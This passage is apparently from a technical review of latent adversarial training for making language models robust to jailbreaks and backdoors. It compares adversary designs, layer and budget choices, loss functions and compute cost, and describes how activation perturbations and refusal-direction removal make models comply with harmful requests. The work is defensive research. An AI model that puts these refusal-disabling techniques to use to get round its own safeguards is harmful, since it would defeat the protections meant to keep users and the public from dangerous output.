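The direction can also change as the model trains. *Latent adversarial training (LAT) improves the representation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared LAT with ordinary safety fine-tuning and embedding-space adversarial training. LAT concentrated the refusal behaviour in fewer directions, and a refusal direction computed from the LAT model was more effective at disabling refusals. Developers who rely on this direction should therefore recompute it during training.

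### Many directions without a target

Chen and colleagues argue that all these adversaries are too narrow. Real jailbreaks obtain harmful material as role-play, hypothetical stories, code or text in another language, whereas a targeted adversary pushes toward an answer prepared in advance, and removing the refusal direction tends to produce plain compliance. The criticism is a little too strong for targeted LAT, since Sheshadri and colleagues selected varied requests and gave each its own harmful answer. But a single model wrote all those answers, so they probably share a style.

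Chen and colleagues' adversary has no target, and it searches for a whole set of directions at once:

1. It starts with $K$ random vectors $v_1, \dots, v_K$, each of length 1.
2. For every vector and every harmful prompt in a small batch, it adds $\lambda v_k$ to the activations at each token position in an early layer. The strength $\lambda$ needs tuning for each model.
3. It measures how far this moves the activations at a deeper layer and averages the result over the prompts. The average shift for vector $v_k$ is $c_k$.
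4. It adjusts the vectors to increase the nuclear norm of the matrix $C = [c_1, \dots, c_K]$, and repeats from step 2.

The main experiments used 64 vectors, added at layer 10, with their effects measured at layer 20, batches of 8 prompts and 10 rounds of adjustment. The outer loop then trained the model to refuse harmful requests under all of these perturbations and to keep its original behaviour on harmless requests.

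The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values. It is large when the columns are long and point in different directions. Two columns of length 3 give a nuclear norm of about 4.2 if they point the same way and 6 if they are perpendicular, so the adversary gains by finding a second effect that differs from the first. Each column is a vector's average shift over prompts, so only vectors that do roughly the same thing to every prompt count. A vector that shifts one prompt by (3, 0) and another by (−3, 0) has an average shift of zero and adds nothing to the norm.

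This objective doesn't refer to harm, but it seems to work because the model normally refuses these prompts, so a large change in its behaviour often means that it stops refusing. Chen and colleagues tracked one search round by round. The grader rated 17% of the answers harmful with random starting vectors, 72% after two rounds of adjustment, and 67% at the end of the trace. The harmful answers also became more varied, with different directions leading to role-play, code, other languages and direct compliance. The remaining third of the answers weren't rated harmful, so some of the method's effort is still wasted.

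Chen and colleagues tested the trained models on seven jailbreak attacks. They compared their method with targeted LAT, ReFAT, Deep-Refusal and DAT, a 2026 variant of targeted LAT that generates more varied prompts but keeps a fixed harmful target. The table gives the average StrongREJECT score over the seven attacks. StrongREJECT is an automatic grader of harmful answers. Lower scores are better, and they aren't attack success rates.

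| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4 | 15.7 | 50.8 |
| Targeted LAT | 10.2 | 6.6 | 12.7 |
| ReFAT | 8.9 | 7.2 | 12.1 |
| Deep-Refusal | 9.0 | 6.7 | 11.9 |
| DAT | 8.7 | 6.3 | 10.9 |
| Target-free, 64 directions | 4.1 | 4.2 | 5.3 |

The four older methods performed similarly, and removing the refusal direction did about as well as targeted LAT without needing any harmful answers. The target-free method did clearly better on average. It also refused fewer harmless borderline requests than the other methods on Qwen and Llama, though not on Mistral.

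Much of the target-free method's lead comes from one attack, CodeChameleon, which disguises requests as programming tasks. On Llama-3, targeted LAT reduced the CodeChameleon score only from 22.3 to 19.2, while the target-free method reduced it to 8.3. This fits Chen and colleagues' argument, since some of their directions produced code. Without CodeChameleon, the Llama-3 averages are 4.5 for targeted LAT and 3.5 for the target-free method. Targeted LAT did slightly better on the few-shot attack. On Qwen and Mistral, the target-free average is still less than half that of targeted LAT.

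The targeted LAT baseline may also be weaker than the original method. Chen and colleagues describe targeted LAT as adding a single vector at one layer. Sheshadri and colleagues let the perturbation differ from token to token, and found that perturbing several layers usually worked better. If the baseline used a single vector at one layer, the table understates what targeted LAT can do.

To find out why their method worked, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in four ways:

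- with no adversary
- with one targeted direction
- with all 512 directions from a larger search
- with the 64 most dissimilar of those 512

The 64 dissimilar directions gave as much robustness as all 512. The single targeted direction was better than no adversary but clearly worse than either set. Chen and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on how varied the directions are, not on how many there are.

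The experiment supports only part of that. It shows that 448 of the directions were unnecessary, but the comparison with targeted LAT changes both the objective and the number of directions. A run with 64 similar directions or 64 different harmful targets would have separated the effect of variety from the effect of number. In a separate test, robustness improved most between 16 and 64 directions and very little after that, while refusals of harmless requests rose slightly.

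Chen and colleagues count $2T/K$ passes per perturbation for their search, where $T$ is the number of rounds and $K$ is the number of directions. With 10 rounds and 64 directions, that is 0.31 passes, compared with 20 for targeted LAT. The measured time was 0.012 seconds per perturbation, or about 0.77 seconds for all 64, slightly less than the 0.85 seconds for one targeted perturbation. The search is faster per perturbation because the processor handles all the directions in parallel, not because it does less arithmetic, and this takes roughly 64 times as much memory for activations.

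Chen and colleagues also point out that LAT in general is limited because adding a vector to the activations explores only straight-line directions close to the states that the training prompts produce. Real jailbreaks probably change activations in more complicated ways that depend on the prompt.

### A rule for choosing

The choice depends mainly on what the developer can supply:

| Adversary | Data needed, besides prompts and desired outputs | Cost of the search |
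|---|---|---|
| Random noise | None | Almost none |
| Untargeted | None | One forward and one backward pass per step |
| Targeted | Examples of the bad output | One forward and one backward pass per step |
| Refusal direction removed | Separate sets of harmful and harmless prompts | One forward pass |
| Target-free set | Harmful prompts | As for targeted, with about $K$ times the activation memory |

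Targeted LAT is the sensible default when examples of the bad output are available or another model can generate them. It works against jailbreaks and backdoors and for unlearning, and it did better than untargeted LAT in a direct comparison. Developers can expect the model to lose a few points of general ability.

Removing the refusal direction is a good choice when refusal is the only concern and the developer either has little computing time or doesn't want to store harmful answers. The target-free method has the best jailbreak scores of the five, and it makes sense for a developer who has enough memory and expects attacks in many styles. But the evidence for it comes from one research group and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so it would be reasonable to run targeted LAT alongside it before relying on it.

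Untargeted LAT is for cases where the developer knows what the model should do but can't describe the failure, which is rarely true when training a model to refuse harmful requests. Whichever adversary the developer picks, a run with random noise of the same length as the adversary's perturbations is worth including, because it takes little compute and shows whether searching for perturbations works better than choosing them at random.

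It also helps to read some of what the model writes while perturbed. If the text is mostly gibberish, training is correcting the wrong failure. The adversary's objective may be the cause, but even a well-chosen objective produces gibberish when the perturbation is too large.

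## Choosing where and how far to perturb

A developer using LAT has to decide which activations the adversary may change and by how much. In a 2022 post, Jermyn proposed that the adversary should avoid layers near the output, change only a few activations, and change them by a bounded amount. Later studies have all kept some bound on the size of the change, but they have dropped the limit on the number of activations and often perturb layers near the output.

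### Which layer

When a perturbation is applied near the output, few layers can learn to counteract it, because the layers before it have already run. At the last layer, an adversary could simply raise the score of a bad token.

Casper and colleagues' results on text favoured early layers, although their rationale for LAT gives a reason not to perturb very early. They expected LAT to work because deeper layers represent concepts more abstractly, and the first few layers have done little of that abstraction. They tested the layers of DeBERTa-v3-large, the 24-layer text classifier, setting the budget at each layer to the same proportion of the activations' length to keep the comparison fair. When they averaged ordinary and robust performance over three runs, most early layers did fairly well and layer 3 did best.

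They also chose an early layer for Llama-2-7B. Perturbing the residual stream consistently worked better than perturbing the queries, keys and values, the vectors that attention uses to decide what to copy between positions.

Their image classifier is an exception to Jermyn's rule about perturbing far from the output. They perturbed it after all its main blocks, with only an averaging step and one final layer left, and this was the task where LAT did best. Perhaps the earlier layers learned to keep the classes further apart, which would help however few layers come after the perturbation.

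The choice of layer hardly matters for some purposes. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, used a variant of LAT to make models answer reworded questions more consistently. On Mistral-7B, average performance changed little from layer to layer, though layers 12 and 20 did slightly better.

When LAT is added to another method, that method can restrict where to perturb. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains a model so that, on text it should forget, the activations at a chosen layer match a random vector. An adversary that acts after that layer can't affect this loss. Sheshadri and colleagues tried several combinations and got the best results by perturbing the activations immediately before the RMU layer. Perturbing two layers before it required a smaller budget, because otherwise the adversary stopped the model from unlearning.

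### How many layers

Sheshadri and colleagues typically got better results from perturbing several layers than from perturbing one, though they don't give figures for this comparison. They settled on four layers, spread evenly through the network. The extra layers add little compute, since one backward pass gives the gradients for all four perturbations.

A list of layer numbers doesn't carry over to a model of a different depth. Layer 24 is near the end of a 26-layer model but only a little past the middle of a 42-layer one. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) use LAT to stop models from repeating private details in the documents they process. They choose layers by relative depth, placing the four perturbations at about 20%, 45%, 70% and 90% of the way through the model. That gives layers 7, 16, 25 and 32 in a 36-layer model, and layers 8,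 19, 29 and 38 in a 42-layer one.

Each of the four perturbations usually has its own budget, so the adversary is stronger than one with the same budget at a single layer. Because the residual stream is a running sum, four perturbations of length 6 in the same direction could add up to 24 by the last layer if the layers in between left them unchanged. Switching from one layer to four will therefore probably require a smaller budget at each.

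### Which token positions

In targeted LAT for jailbreaks, the adversary and the model train on different completions of the same prompt. The inner loop runs the model on a harmful request followed by a harmful answer, and searches for a perturbation that makes that answer likely. The outer loop then trains the model on the same request followed by a refusal, with the same perturbation in place.

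Sheshadri and colleagues perturb only the 30 prompt positions, because only those are the same in both runs. If the perturbation also covered the answer, the outer loop would have to take a vector fitted to, say, the twelfth word of the harmful answer and add it to the twelfth word of the refusal, where it would be meaningless. Most of the other 200 vectors would have no matching word in the refusal. Perturbing the prompt still affects the answer, because attention carries information from the prompt to every later token.

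This restriction also makes the training resemble most jailbreaks, in which the attacker controls the prompt and the model writes the answer. Prefilling attacks are an exception, because the attacker also writes the start of the answer.

The mismatch doesn't arise when both loops use the same text. In unlearning by gradient ascent, for example, the adversary makes a passage more likely and the model learns to make the same passage less likely, so the perturbation can cover the whole passage. Chen and colleagues also avoid the mismatch by adding the same vector at every position, which works for a text of any length.

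### Settings that researchers have used

| Study | Task and model | Where | Budget and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Text classification, DeBERTa-v3-large | Layer 3 of 24 | Several budgets compared |
| Casper and colleagues | Forgetting undesirable text, Llama-2-7B | Layer 4 of 32 | Several budgets compared |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Jailbreaks, Llama-2-7B | Word vectors and layers 8, 16, 24, 30 | Budget chosen by a sweep |
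| Sheshadri and colleagues | Backdoors, five chat models | Layers 4, 12, 20, 28 | Budget chosen by a sweep |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Unlearning with RMU, Zephyr-7B | Just before the RMU layer | Budget chosen by a sweep |
| *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* | Jailbreaks, four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters | Word vectors and layers 8, 16, 24 | Budget 6, 16 steps |
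| Duddu and He | Leaks of private text, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | Four layers, at 20% to 90% of depth | Budget 2, 8 steps |
| Chen and colleagues | Jailbreaks, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | Layer 10 | Fixed length of 15 (Qwen) or 1.5 (Llama, Mistral), 10 steps |

### Which norm

These studies mostly limit the L2 norm of the perturbation, which allows either a few large changes or many small ones. Gradient steps usually change nearly all the activations a little, which is how Jermyn's second limit disappeared.

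It probably wasn't a great loss. A concept in the residual stream is usually a direction that involves many activations at once, so an adversary that could change only a handful of them might be unable to produce the failures that matter. Limiting how many concepts the adversary may change would be closer to Jermyn's idea, but it would require a tool such as a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into a small number of features, many of them interpretable. None of the studies in the table tries this with LAT.

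### Why a budget doesn't carry over to another model

The same perturbation budget can be large for one model and small for another, because their activations differ in scale. Each layer of a typical language model rescales the residual stream before using it, so the direction of an activation vector matters more than its length. A perturbation of length 6 can turn a vector of length 10 by up to 37 degrees, but a vector of length 200 by less than 2.

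Chen and colleagues needed a strength of 15 for Qwen2.5-7B but only 1.5 for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, at the same layer and with the same method. The table below shows what can happen when every model gets the same recipe, using the LAT baseline from *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*. Each cell gives the score before and after training. Safety is 100 minus the average StrongREJECT score, fluency is a language model's rating of how well written the answers to harmful requests are, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise, harmless instructions.

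| Model | Safety | Fluency | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 → 91.3 | 100 → 95.2 | 65.7 → 44.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 → 99.3 | 100 → 86.1 | 81.1 → 25.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 99.8 | 99.8 → 31.6 | 84.5 → 17.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 → 79.5 | 99.8 → 100 | 80.2 → 76.5 |

The recipe made Llama almost perfectly safe by this measure, but left it unable to follow simple instructions. Qwen lost hardly any capability but gained much less safety. The perturbation strengths that Chen and colleagues chose may partly explain the difference, since a budget that is large for Llama would be small for Qwen. The learning rate for the weights may also have contributed, because it was the same for all four models and could have suited some better than others.

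The scale of activations can differ within a model too. Residual stream vectors usually grow in norm with depth because each layer adds to them, so a budget of 6 at every layer allows a proportionally much larger change to the word vectors than to the activations at layer 24.

The budget is more useful when stated as a proportion of the typical activation length at the perturbed layer, as in Casper and colleagues' layer sweep. This also prevents a model from weakening the perturbation by lengthening its activations, as long as the budget grows with them. Miyato and colleagues normalized their word vectors to prevent the same problem.

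Anyone copying a budget also needs to know whether it limits the perturbation to the whole prompt or to each token's vector. A limit of 6 on the whole prompt is much tighter than a limit of 6 on each token's vector, which for 30 tokens allows a total perturbation length of about 33. The strengths that Chen and colleagues report apply to each token.

### How many steps

More PGD steps make the adversary stronger but take more compute. Published runs use 8 to 16 steps. Fewer may sometimes be enough, since the search by Chen and colleagues produced few additional harmful answers after its second round.

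The number and size of the steps can matter more than the budget. If the inner loop uses Adam, a common optimizer, each step changes every number in the perturbation by roughly the learning rate. If the perturbation starts at zero and the learning rate is 0.001, which both Duddu and He and the sparse-autoencoder study used, 16 steps change each number by about 0.016. In a model of width 4,096, this moves one token's vector a distance of about 1, and the activations for a whole 30-token prompt about 5.6. Both distances are below a budget of 6, so the projection would have no effect and raising the budget would change nothing.

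Those studies may have used a different optimizer or starting point, so this calculation doesn't show that their budgets had no effect. But the problem is easy to check for. If the perturbation is nearly always shorter than the budget when the inner loop ends, its length is limited by the steps rather than the budget.

### Keeping perturbations close to real activations

A ball allows equally large perturbations in every direction, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Much of the ball may therefore consist of activations that no prompt produces. Researchers have tried several ways to restrict the adversary to a more realistic region.

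Casper and colleagues clipped perturbed activations to the range of the unperturbed activations in the same batch. This prevents extreme values, but the limit is loose because they used one range for all neurons, and a single neuron with very large values widens it for all the others.

**Normalized distance.** In some runs, the same researchers multiplied each entry of the perturbation by the standard deviation of that activation in the batch. This lets the adversary change an activation more if it normally varies more. They found no clear difference between this and the ordinary L2 limit in tests on images, text classification and text generation.

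Scaling each activation separately ignores how activations vary together. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They rescaled the activations so that every such direction had the same spread, a step called **whitening**, then limited the perturbation to a ball in the rescaled space and converted it back to the original space. If activations typically vary by 10 in one direction and by 0.5 in another, a ball of radius 1 lets the adversary move up to 10 in the first direction or 0.5 in the second.

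They tried this when training Llama-2-7B to forget the Harry Potter books, computing the directions from passages of the books and from rewritten versions without the Potter-specific content. They report weaker unlearning but a better trade-off with general ability. The original model scored 0.575 on a measure of how much a model reveals about the books after reading a summary of them. LAT lowered this to 0.039 without whitening and to 0.119 with it.

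Whitening's benefit for general ability is doubtful. After LAT, the model's MMLU accuracy was nearly the same with whitening (44.0%) as without it (43.9%). Whitening looks better only when each score is compared with its own experiment's baseline without LAT, because accuracy rose from 43.2% in the whitening experiment and fell from 45.6% in the other. The whitening experiment also trained a low-rank adapter (a small set of added weights), so whitening may not have caused these differences.

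**Limiting the change in loss.** Fu and Barez wanted perturbations that act like paraphrases. They gave Llama-2-13b-chat 100 questions, each reworded ten ways. The rewording with the worst answer tended to be further from the original question in activation space than rewordings typically are from one another. This distance correlated modestly with the drop in answer quality (0.36).

Their adversary therefore tries to move as far as possible without changing the meaning. Ordinary LAT limits the length of the perturbation and maximizes the loss. Fu and Barez limit the change in the loss and maximize the length:

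$$\max_\delta \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \big|L(g(f(x)+\delta), y) - L(g(f(x)), y)\big| \le \epsilon.$$

Here $\epsilon$ limits the loss, and $y$ is the desired answer. The reasoning is that a rewording with the same meaning shouldn't make the right answer much less likely. PGD doesn't work with this limit because it has no simple way to shrink a perturbation back into the allowed region. Instead, the inner loop adds a penalty for breaking the limit. It alternates between adjusting the perturbation and the penalty's weight, which rises while the perturbation breaks the limit and falls otherwise.

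The limit on a perturbation's length is a poor measure of how much the perturbation changes meaning. A perturbation in a direction that the model ignores can be very long without changing the loss, and it doesn't correspond to any paraphrase. Fu and Barez tried limits of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, and the perturbation grew at much the same rate under all three, which suggests that its length depended more on the number of steps than on the limit.

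The results are also hard to interpret. Fu and Barez measured how often a judge preferred the model's answer to GPT-4's, counting only the model's worst result across the rewordings of each question. In an ablation on Llama-3-8B, this worst-case win rate was 4.98% for the full method and 1.56% without the limit on the loss. But in their main comparison, on the same model and benchmark, the full method scored 1.99%, ordinary LAT 2.04% and plain fine-tuning 1.44%. The full method's two scores differ by 3.0 points, almost as much as the 3.4-point gain attributed to the limit. None of these experiments tested jailbreaks, so they give no reason to prefer this adversary for safety training.

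None of the four refinements has clearly beaten a plain L2 ball, so a developer can start with the ball and concentrate on tuning its radius.

### Finding the right budget

Researchers usually still choose a perturbation budget by trying several. In the most informative published sweep, Chen and colleagues varied the strength of their target-free adversary on Qwen2.5-7B. They measured how harmful the perturbed model's answers were and how well the model resisted jailbreaks after training.

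As the perturbation strength increased from 5 to 15, the perturbed answers became much more harmful and more varied, and the trained model became much more robust. Above 15, the answers became still more varied but less harmful, which Chen and colleagues attribute to less coherent output. The trained model also became slightly less robust, refused harmless requests clearly more often, and wrote less helpful answers.

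The strength at which the adversary got the most harmful answers was also the best strength for training. If this holds for other models, a developer could find a good strength by running only the adversary on the original model at several strengths, which takes much less compute than a full training run at each. The evidence is one sweep on one model with one kind of adversary, so this method would serve to narrow the range before trying a few full runs.

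A budget is too small if the adversary never succeeds, even against the original model. The outer loop then trains the model to refuse where it already refuses, and the result will be about the same as ordinary refusal training but take several times the compute. Running the search with more steps is worth trying before raising the budget, because if the adversary then starts to succeed, the budget was large enough and the search was too short.

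A budget is too large if the adversary still succeeds on almost every prompt late in training and the model's loss under perturbation hardly falls. The RMU runs that failed to unlearn are an example. Incoherent output is another sign, and it can appear before training starts. A perturbation this large may erase most of the prompt's information, so the model can't learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones while perturbed. It may instead learn to refuse whenever its activations are unusual, which would explain the extra refusals in the sweep.

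With a suitable perturbation budget, the adversary often elicits readable harmful answers early in training and succeeds less often as training continues. If its success rate drops to zero within a few updates, the model may have learned to resist only this particular search. Rerunning the adversary with more steps, or from a different random start, will show whether it can still succeed within the same perturbation budget.

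## Running the training, with a worked example

Refusal training with LAT uses two datasets. One contains triples of a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\tilde{y}$. The other contains harmless requests with ordinary helpful answers, and it keeps the model from losing its abilities or refusing everything.

To get varied harmful requests, Sheshadri and colleagues gave Mistral-7B some examples from AdvBench, a public collection, and had it write new ones like them. They kept requests of intermediate length, grouped similar ones and took one from each group, which left near-copies out of the training set. The harmless requests came from UltraChat, an existing dataset of conversations.

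*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* reports that targeted LAT usually uses 4,947 harmful requests and 165,297 harmless ones, or about 33 harmless requests for each harmful one.

### One round of training

1. Draw a batch of triples and a batch of harmless requests.
2. Freeze the weights and run PGD on the perturbation $\delta$ to lower the attack loss, keeping $\delta$ within its budget. Only the activations at the request's tokens change.
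3. Hold $\delta$ fixed and compute the defence loss with $\delta$ still in place.
4. Remove $\delta$ and compute the benign loss on the harmless batch.
5. Add the defence loss and the benign loss, and update the weights to lower the sum.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a few times if desired, then discard $\delta$ and start again with new batches.

The personality study and *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* both use 16 PGD steps followed by four weight updates.

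### The three losses

Write $P_\delta$ for the probabilities that the model computes when $\delta$ is in place, so that $P_\delta(y) = P(y \mid g(f(x)+\delta))$. In this notation, the attack loss already given for jailbreaks is $-\log P_\delta(\tilde{y}) - \log(1 - P_\delta(y))$. Sheshadri and colleagues swap the two answers to get the defence loss:

$$L_{\text{defence}} = \underbrace{-\log P_\delta(y)}_{\text{toward}} \; \underbrace{-\log\big(1 - P_\delta(\tilde{y})\big)}_{\text{away}}.$$

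The "toward" term trains the model to write the refusal, but it uses only requests followed by refusals, so it doesn't train the model on harmful answers that have already begun. The "away" term uses the request followed by the harmful answer and trains the model to make that answer less likely, including its later words. This gives the model some practice at not continuing a harmful answer once it has started.

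The away term is $-\log(1-P_\delta(\tilde{y}))$, whose gradient shrinks as the harmful token becomes less likely. When the token's probability is 0.01, the gradient with respect to the token's score is also 0.01. If the away term were instead $+\log P_\delta(\tilde{y})$, the toward loss with its sign reversed, that gradient would be 0.99, and the loss could keep falling indefinitely.

An implementation has to apply the away term to each token separately. If the model gives each token of a 200-token harmful answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about $7 \times 10^{-10}$. Then $1 - P_\delta(\tilde{y})$ is almost exactly 1, and the loss and its gradient are almost zero, even though the model is very likely to write something close to that answer. Applied separately, the term gives a loss of 2.3 per token, which is a strong signal. The formula above doesn't show the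 sum over tokens, but Sheshadri and colleagues write it out in the loss they use for unlearning.

The model's total loss is

$$L_{\text{model}} = L_{\text{defence}} + L_{\text{benign}},$$

where the benign loss always uses unperturbed activations. It comes in two versions, which are easier to compare with an example in hand.

### A round worked by hand

Take an invented model that can only refuse or comply. At the perturbed layer, its activation $l$ has two numbers, and it refuses with probability

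$$P(\text{refuse}) = \sigma(w \cdot l + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

with $w = (1.2, 1.6)$ and $b = 0$. A harmful request produces $l = (1, 1)$. The score is $1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8$, so the model refuses with probability 0.943.

**The inner loop.** The score falls fastest when $l$ points directly opposite $w$. Since $w$ has length 2, the worst perturbation of length 1 is $-w/2 = (-0.6, -0.8)$, which moves the activation to $(0.4, 0.2)$ and the score to 0.8. Each unit of perturbation length lowers the score by 2. PGD would find the worst perturbation easily in this model, because the gradient always points along the same line.

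With only two possible responses, complying is the same as not refusing, so the toward and away terms are equal, and the table uses only the toward term. Its last column gives the size of the gradient with respect to $b$, which is one minus the probability of refusing.

| Length of perturbation | Score | Probability of refusing | Loss | Gradient on $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 0.943 | 0.059 | 0.057 |
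| 1 | 0.8 | 0.690 | 0.371 | 0.310 |
| 2 | −1.2 | 0.231 | 1.463 | 0.769 |

The model already refuses this request 94% of the time, so it would learn little more from ordinary refusal training on it. Adding a perturbation of length 1 makes the gradient from the same request more than five times as large.

Suppose the outer loop changes only $b$, with a step size of 1. One step after the attack of length 1 raises $b$ from 0 to 0.310. The perturbed score becomes 1.110, so the model refuses under attack with probability 0.752 instead of 0.690. A step based on the unperturbed request would have raised that probability only to 0.702.

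The new $b$ has a side effect on harmless requests. A borderline one, perhaps a question about how to kill a process on a computer, produces $l = (0.5, -0.5)$, for a score of −0.2 and a refusal probability of 0.450 under the old $b$. The new $b$ raises the score to 0.110 and the refusal probability to 0.527. The defence loss contains no harmless requests, so nothing in it counteracts this increase.

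Changing only $b$ is a crude way to train because it adds the same amount to every request's score. A real update also changes $w$ and the layers around it, so the model can learn to treat the two requests differently. But training encourages this only if the loss includes harmless requests.

### Imitation or KL divergence

One version of the benign loss is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The model learns to imitate reference answers to harmless requests:

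$$L_{\text{benign, SFT}} = -\log P(y \mid g(f(x))).$$

Here $x$ is a harmless request and $y$ its reference answer. The other version penalizes the model for departing from its original predictions:

$$L_{\text{benign, KL}} = \mathrm{KL}\big[P_{\text{original}} \,\|\, P_{\text{current}}\big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are identical. Training computes it at each token of the reference answer. The answer only provides context, so its quality matters less.

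Suppose the original model would begin an answer with "Paris" 70% of the time and "The" 30% of the time, and the reference answer begins with "The". Training the model to imitate the reference pushes the probability of "The" toward 100%, even though the original probabilities were fine. The KL loss is zero when the model's probabilities match the original's, so it gives the model no reason to change them.

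Sheshadri and colleagues used an imitation loss for Llama-2 and a KL loss for the more capable Llama-3, and found that KL generally performed better. They hypothesize that KL helps when the answers in the benign data are worse than the model's own, since imitating them would make the model worse. This is plausible, but their main results don't isolate the effect of the loss because they used a different one for each model.

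In the invented model, imitating a helpful answer to the borderline request gives a gradient of 0.450 on $b$ in the first round, which outweighs the 0.310 from the defence loss. The net step therefore lowers $b$, and refusal under attack falls to 0.659. The KL gradient, by contrast, is zero in the first round because the model hasn't changed yet, and it grows as the model drifts. In the second round it pulls $b$ back by 0.077, while the defence loss pushes it up by 0.248.

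KL also preserves the original model's faults. The invented model refused a harmless request 45% of the time before training, and KL would penalize any move away from that rate. A developer who wants to fix over-refusal needs reference answers that comply with harmless requests. Developers can also combine the two losses, as Duddu and He do with a weighted sum.

How much weight the benign loss gets is another choice. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration*, give each loss its own coefficient:

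$$L = \alpha L_{\text{safety}} + \beta L_{\text{general}}.$$

Raising $\beta$ protects ordinary behaviour at some cost in robustness.

### Which harmless requests to include

A large benign set doesn't prevent over-refusal if it contains the wrong requests. The personality study tested Qwen3-8B on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look toxic. The original model refused 53% of them. After targeted LAT with supervised fine-tuning on harmless data, the trained model refused 99%.

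The invented model suggests why. A plainly harmless request with a score of −5 has a refusal probability of 0.007, and the change in $b$ raises this only to 0.009. The KL gradient from that request is about 0.002, compared with 0.077 from the borderline one. A benign loss computed on thousands of ordinary conversations may therefore barely penalize a shift that makes the model refuse most borderline requests. Including harmless requests that resemble harmful ones should give the benign loss a stronger gradient against this shift.

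LAT doesn't always lead to the 99% result, however. Sheshadri and colleagues' Llama-3 model complied with 99.8% of harmless requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of their harmful ones. The model and test were different, and the training used the KL loss, so it's hard to say which of these explains the different result.

Yi and colleagues deal with over-refusal after training instead. They train a linear classifier at each layer to distinguish harmless requests that look harmful from plainly harmless ones. When a classifier flags a request as the first kind during use, their method shifts the model's activations toward the plainly harmless side, only as far as needed. They say this leaves refusals of truly harmful requests intact. But the classifiers are trained without any truly harmful requests, so they could flag those too, and the shift would then weaken the refusals that training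 had strengthened.

You can also train without a benign loss. The personality study did this with only 66 statements from personality questionnaires, and stopped after 30 steps because the model began to lose ability beyond that point. Early stopping limits how far the model drifts but doesn't control the direction, so this approach depends on measuring ability often.

Those measurements matter even when the attack success rate falls, because the fall can simply mean that training has damaged the model. In the same study, training with randomly shuffled answers also brought the success rate of direct harmful requests down to 5%, but it severely damaged general ability.

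### Adapters

Most LAT runs on chat models don't update all the weights. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains a correction made of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

For a $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix, a rank-64 correction has about 524,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 3% as many. This saves a lot of memory, because the optimizer keeps extra numbers for every weight it trains. Switching the adapter off also gives back the original model, so computing the KL loss doesn't require a second copy in memory.

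The personality study used LoRA adapters of rank 64 in both the attention and feed-forward parts, and Yi and colleagues also trained only adapters. LoRA isn't always the right choice. For unlearning, Sheshadri and colleagues used rank-64 LoRA with gradient ascent, but trained feed-forward weights in full with RMU to match the original version of that method.

### When training fails

The $\log(1-P)$ terms can easily break a run. Many runs use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which any probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1. The code then takes the logarithm of zero, and the loss becomes infinite. This can happen in the first inner loop, because a model that refuses firmly assigns probabilities near 1 to many words in its refusal. It can also happen in the defence loss whenever the adversary succeeds completely. Computing these terms in 32-bit precision, directly from the token scores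 instead of from rounded probabilities, avoids most of these failures.

As a safeguard, Duddu and He leave a token out of the away term once its log-probability is below −5, or a probability of about 0.7%. Training then doesn't keep pushing down harmful tokens that are already very unlikely.

Some combinations of methods are unstable even when the arithmetic is correct. R2D2 (robust refusal dynamic defence) is adversarial training on real text, using token strings that GCG finds. Sheshadri and colleagues tried adding LAT to it, found the training unstable, and left the combination for later work without diagnosing the cause. Adding LAT to embedding-space adversarial training worked, so having more than one adversary doesn't by itself explain the instability. A developer who wants to combine methods should probably get each one working alone first, or it will be hard to tell which is responsible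 if the loss diverges.

### Counting the cost

Sheshadri and colleagues measure compute by counting all forward and backward passes. Each PGD step on the attack loss takes four passes, one forward and one backward on both the harmful answer and the refusal, so sixteen steps take 64. A weight update takes the same four, plus a forward and a backward pass on a harmless example and one forward pass through the original model for the KL loss, for a total of seven.

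With one update per attack, LAT therefore takes 71 passes per update, about ten times as many as refusal training with the same benign loss. With four updates per attack, it takes 92 passes for four updates, or 23 each, so reusing a perturbation saves most of the extra passes. But the second, third and fourth updates use a perturbation optimized against weights that have since changed, so it may have little effect.

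Pass counts don't reflect how well the work runs in parallel. R2D2 needed over 700 times as many passes as LAT but only about 36 times as many GPU-hours. Pass counts also don't reflect that some passes take more computation than others. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* counts arithmetic operations instead. For a model with $N$ parameters, a forward pass takes about $2N$ operations per token, and a backward pass that computes gradients for the weights takes about $4N$. A backward pass that only computes the gradient for the perturbation takes about $2N$, or less if the perturbed layer is partway through the model, because the pass can stop there.

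For a classifier trained on texts of $T$ tokens with $k$ PGD steps, this gives

$$C_{\text{LAT}} = 2(k+3)NT + 2k\rho NT + 8NT,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of layers above the perturbed one. The first term covers all the forward passes, the second the backward passes of the inner loop, and the third the weight update. With 8 steps at layer 4 of a 32-layer model, the total is $43.5NT$, about seven times the $6NT$ of ordinary fine-tuning. The inner loop accounts for two-thirds of it.

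### Cheaper updates and cheaper attacks

That paper, published in July 2026, tries to reduce both parts of the cost. For the weight update, it freezes the whole model and trains a small correction to the activations, a technique called representation fine-tuning (ReFT):

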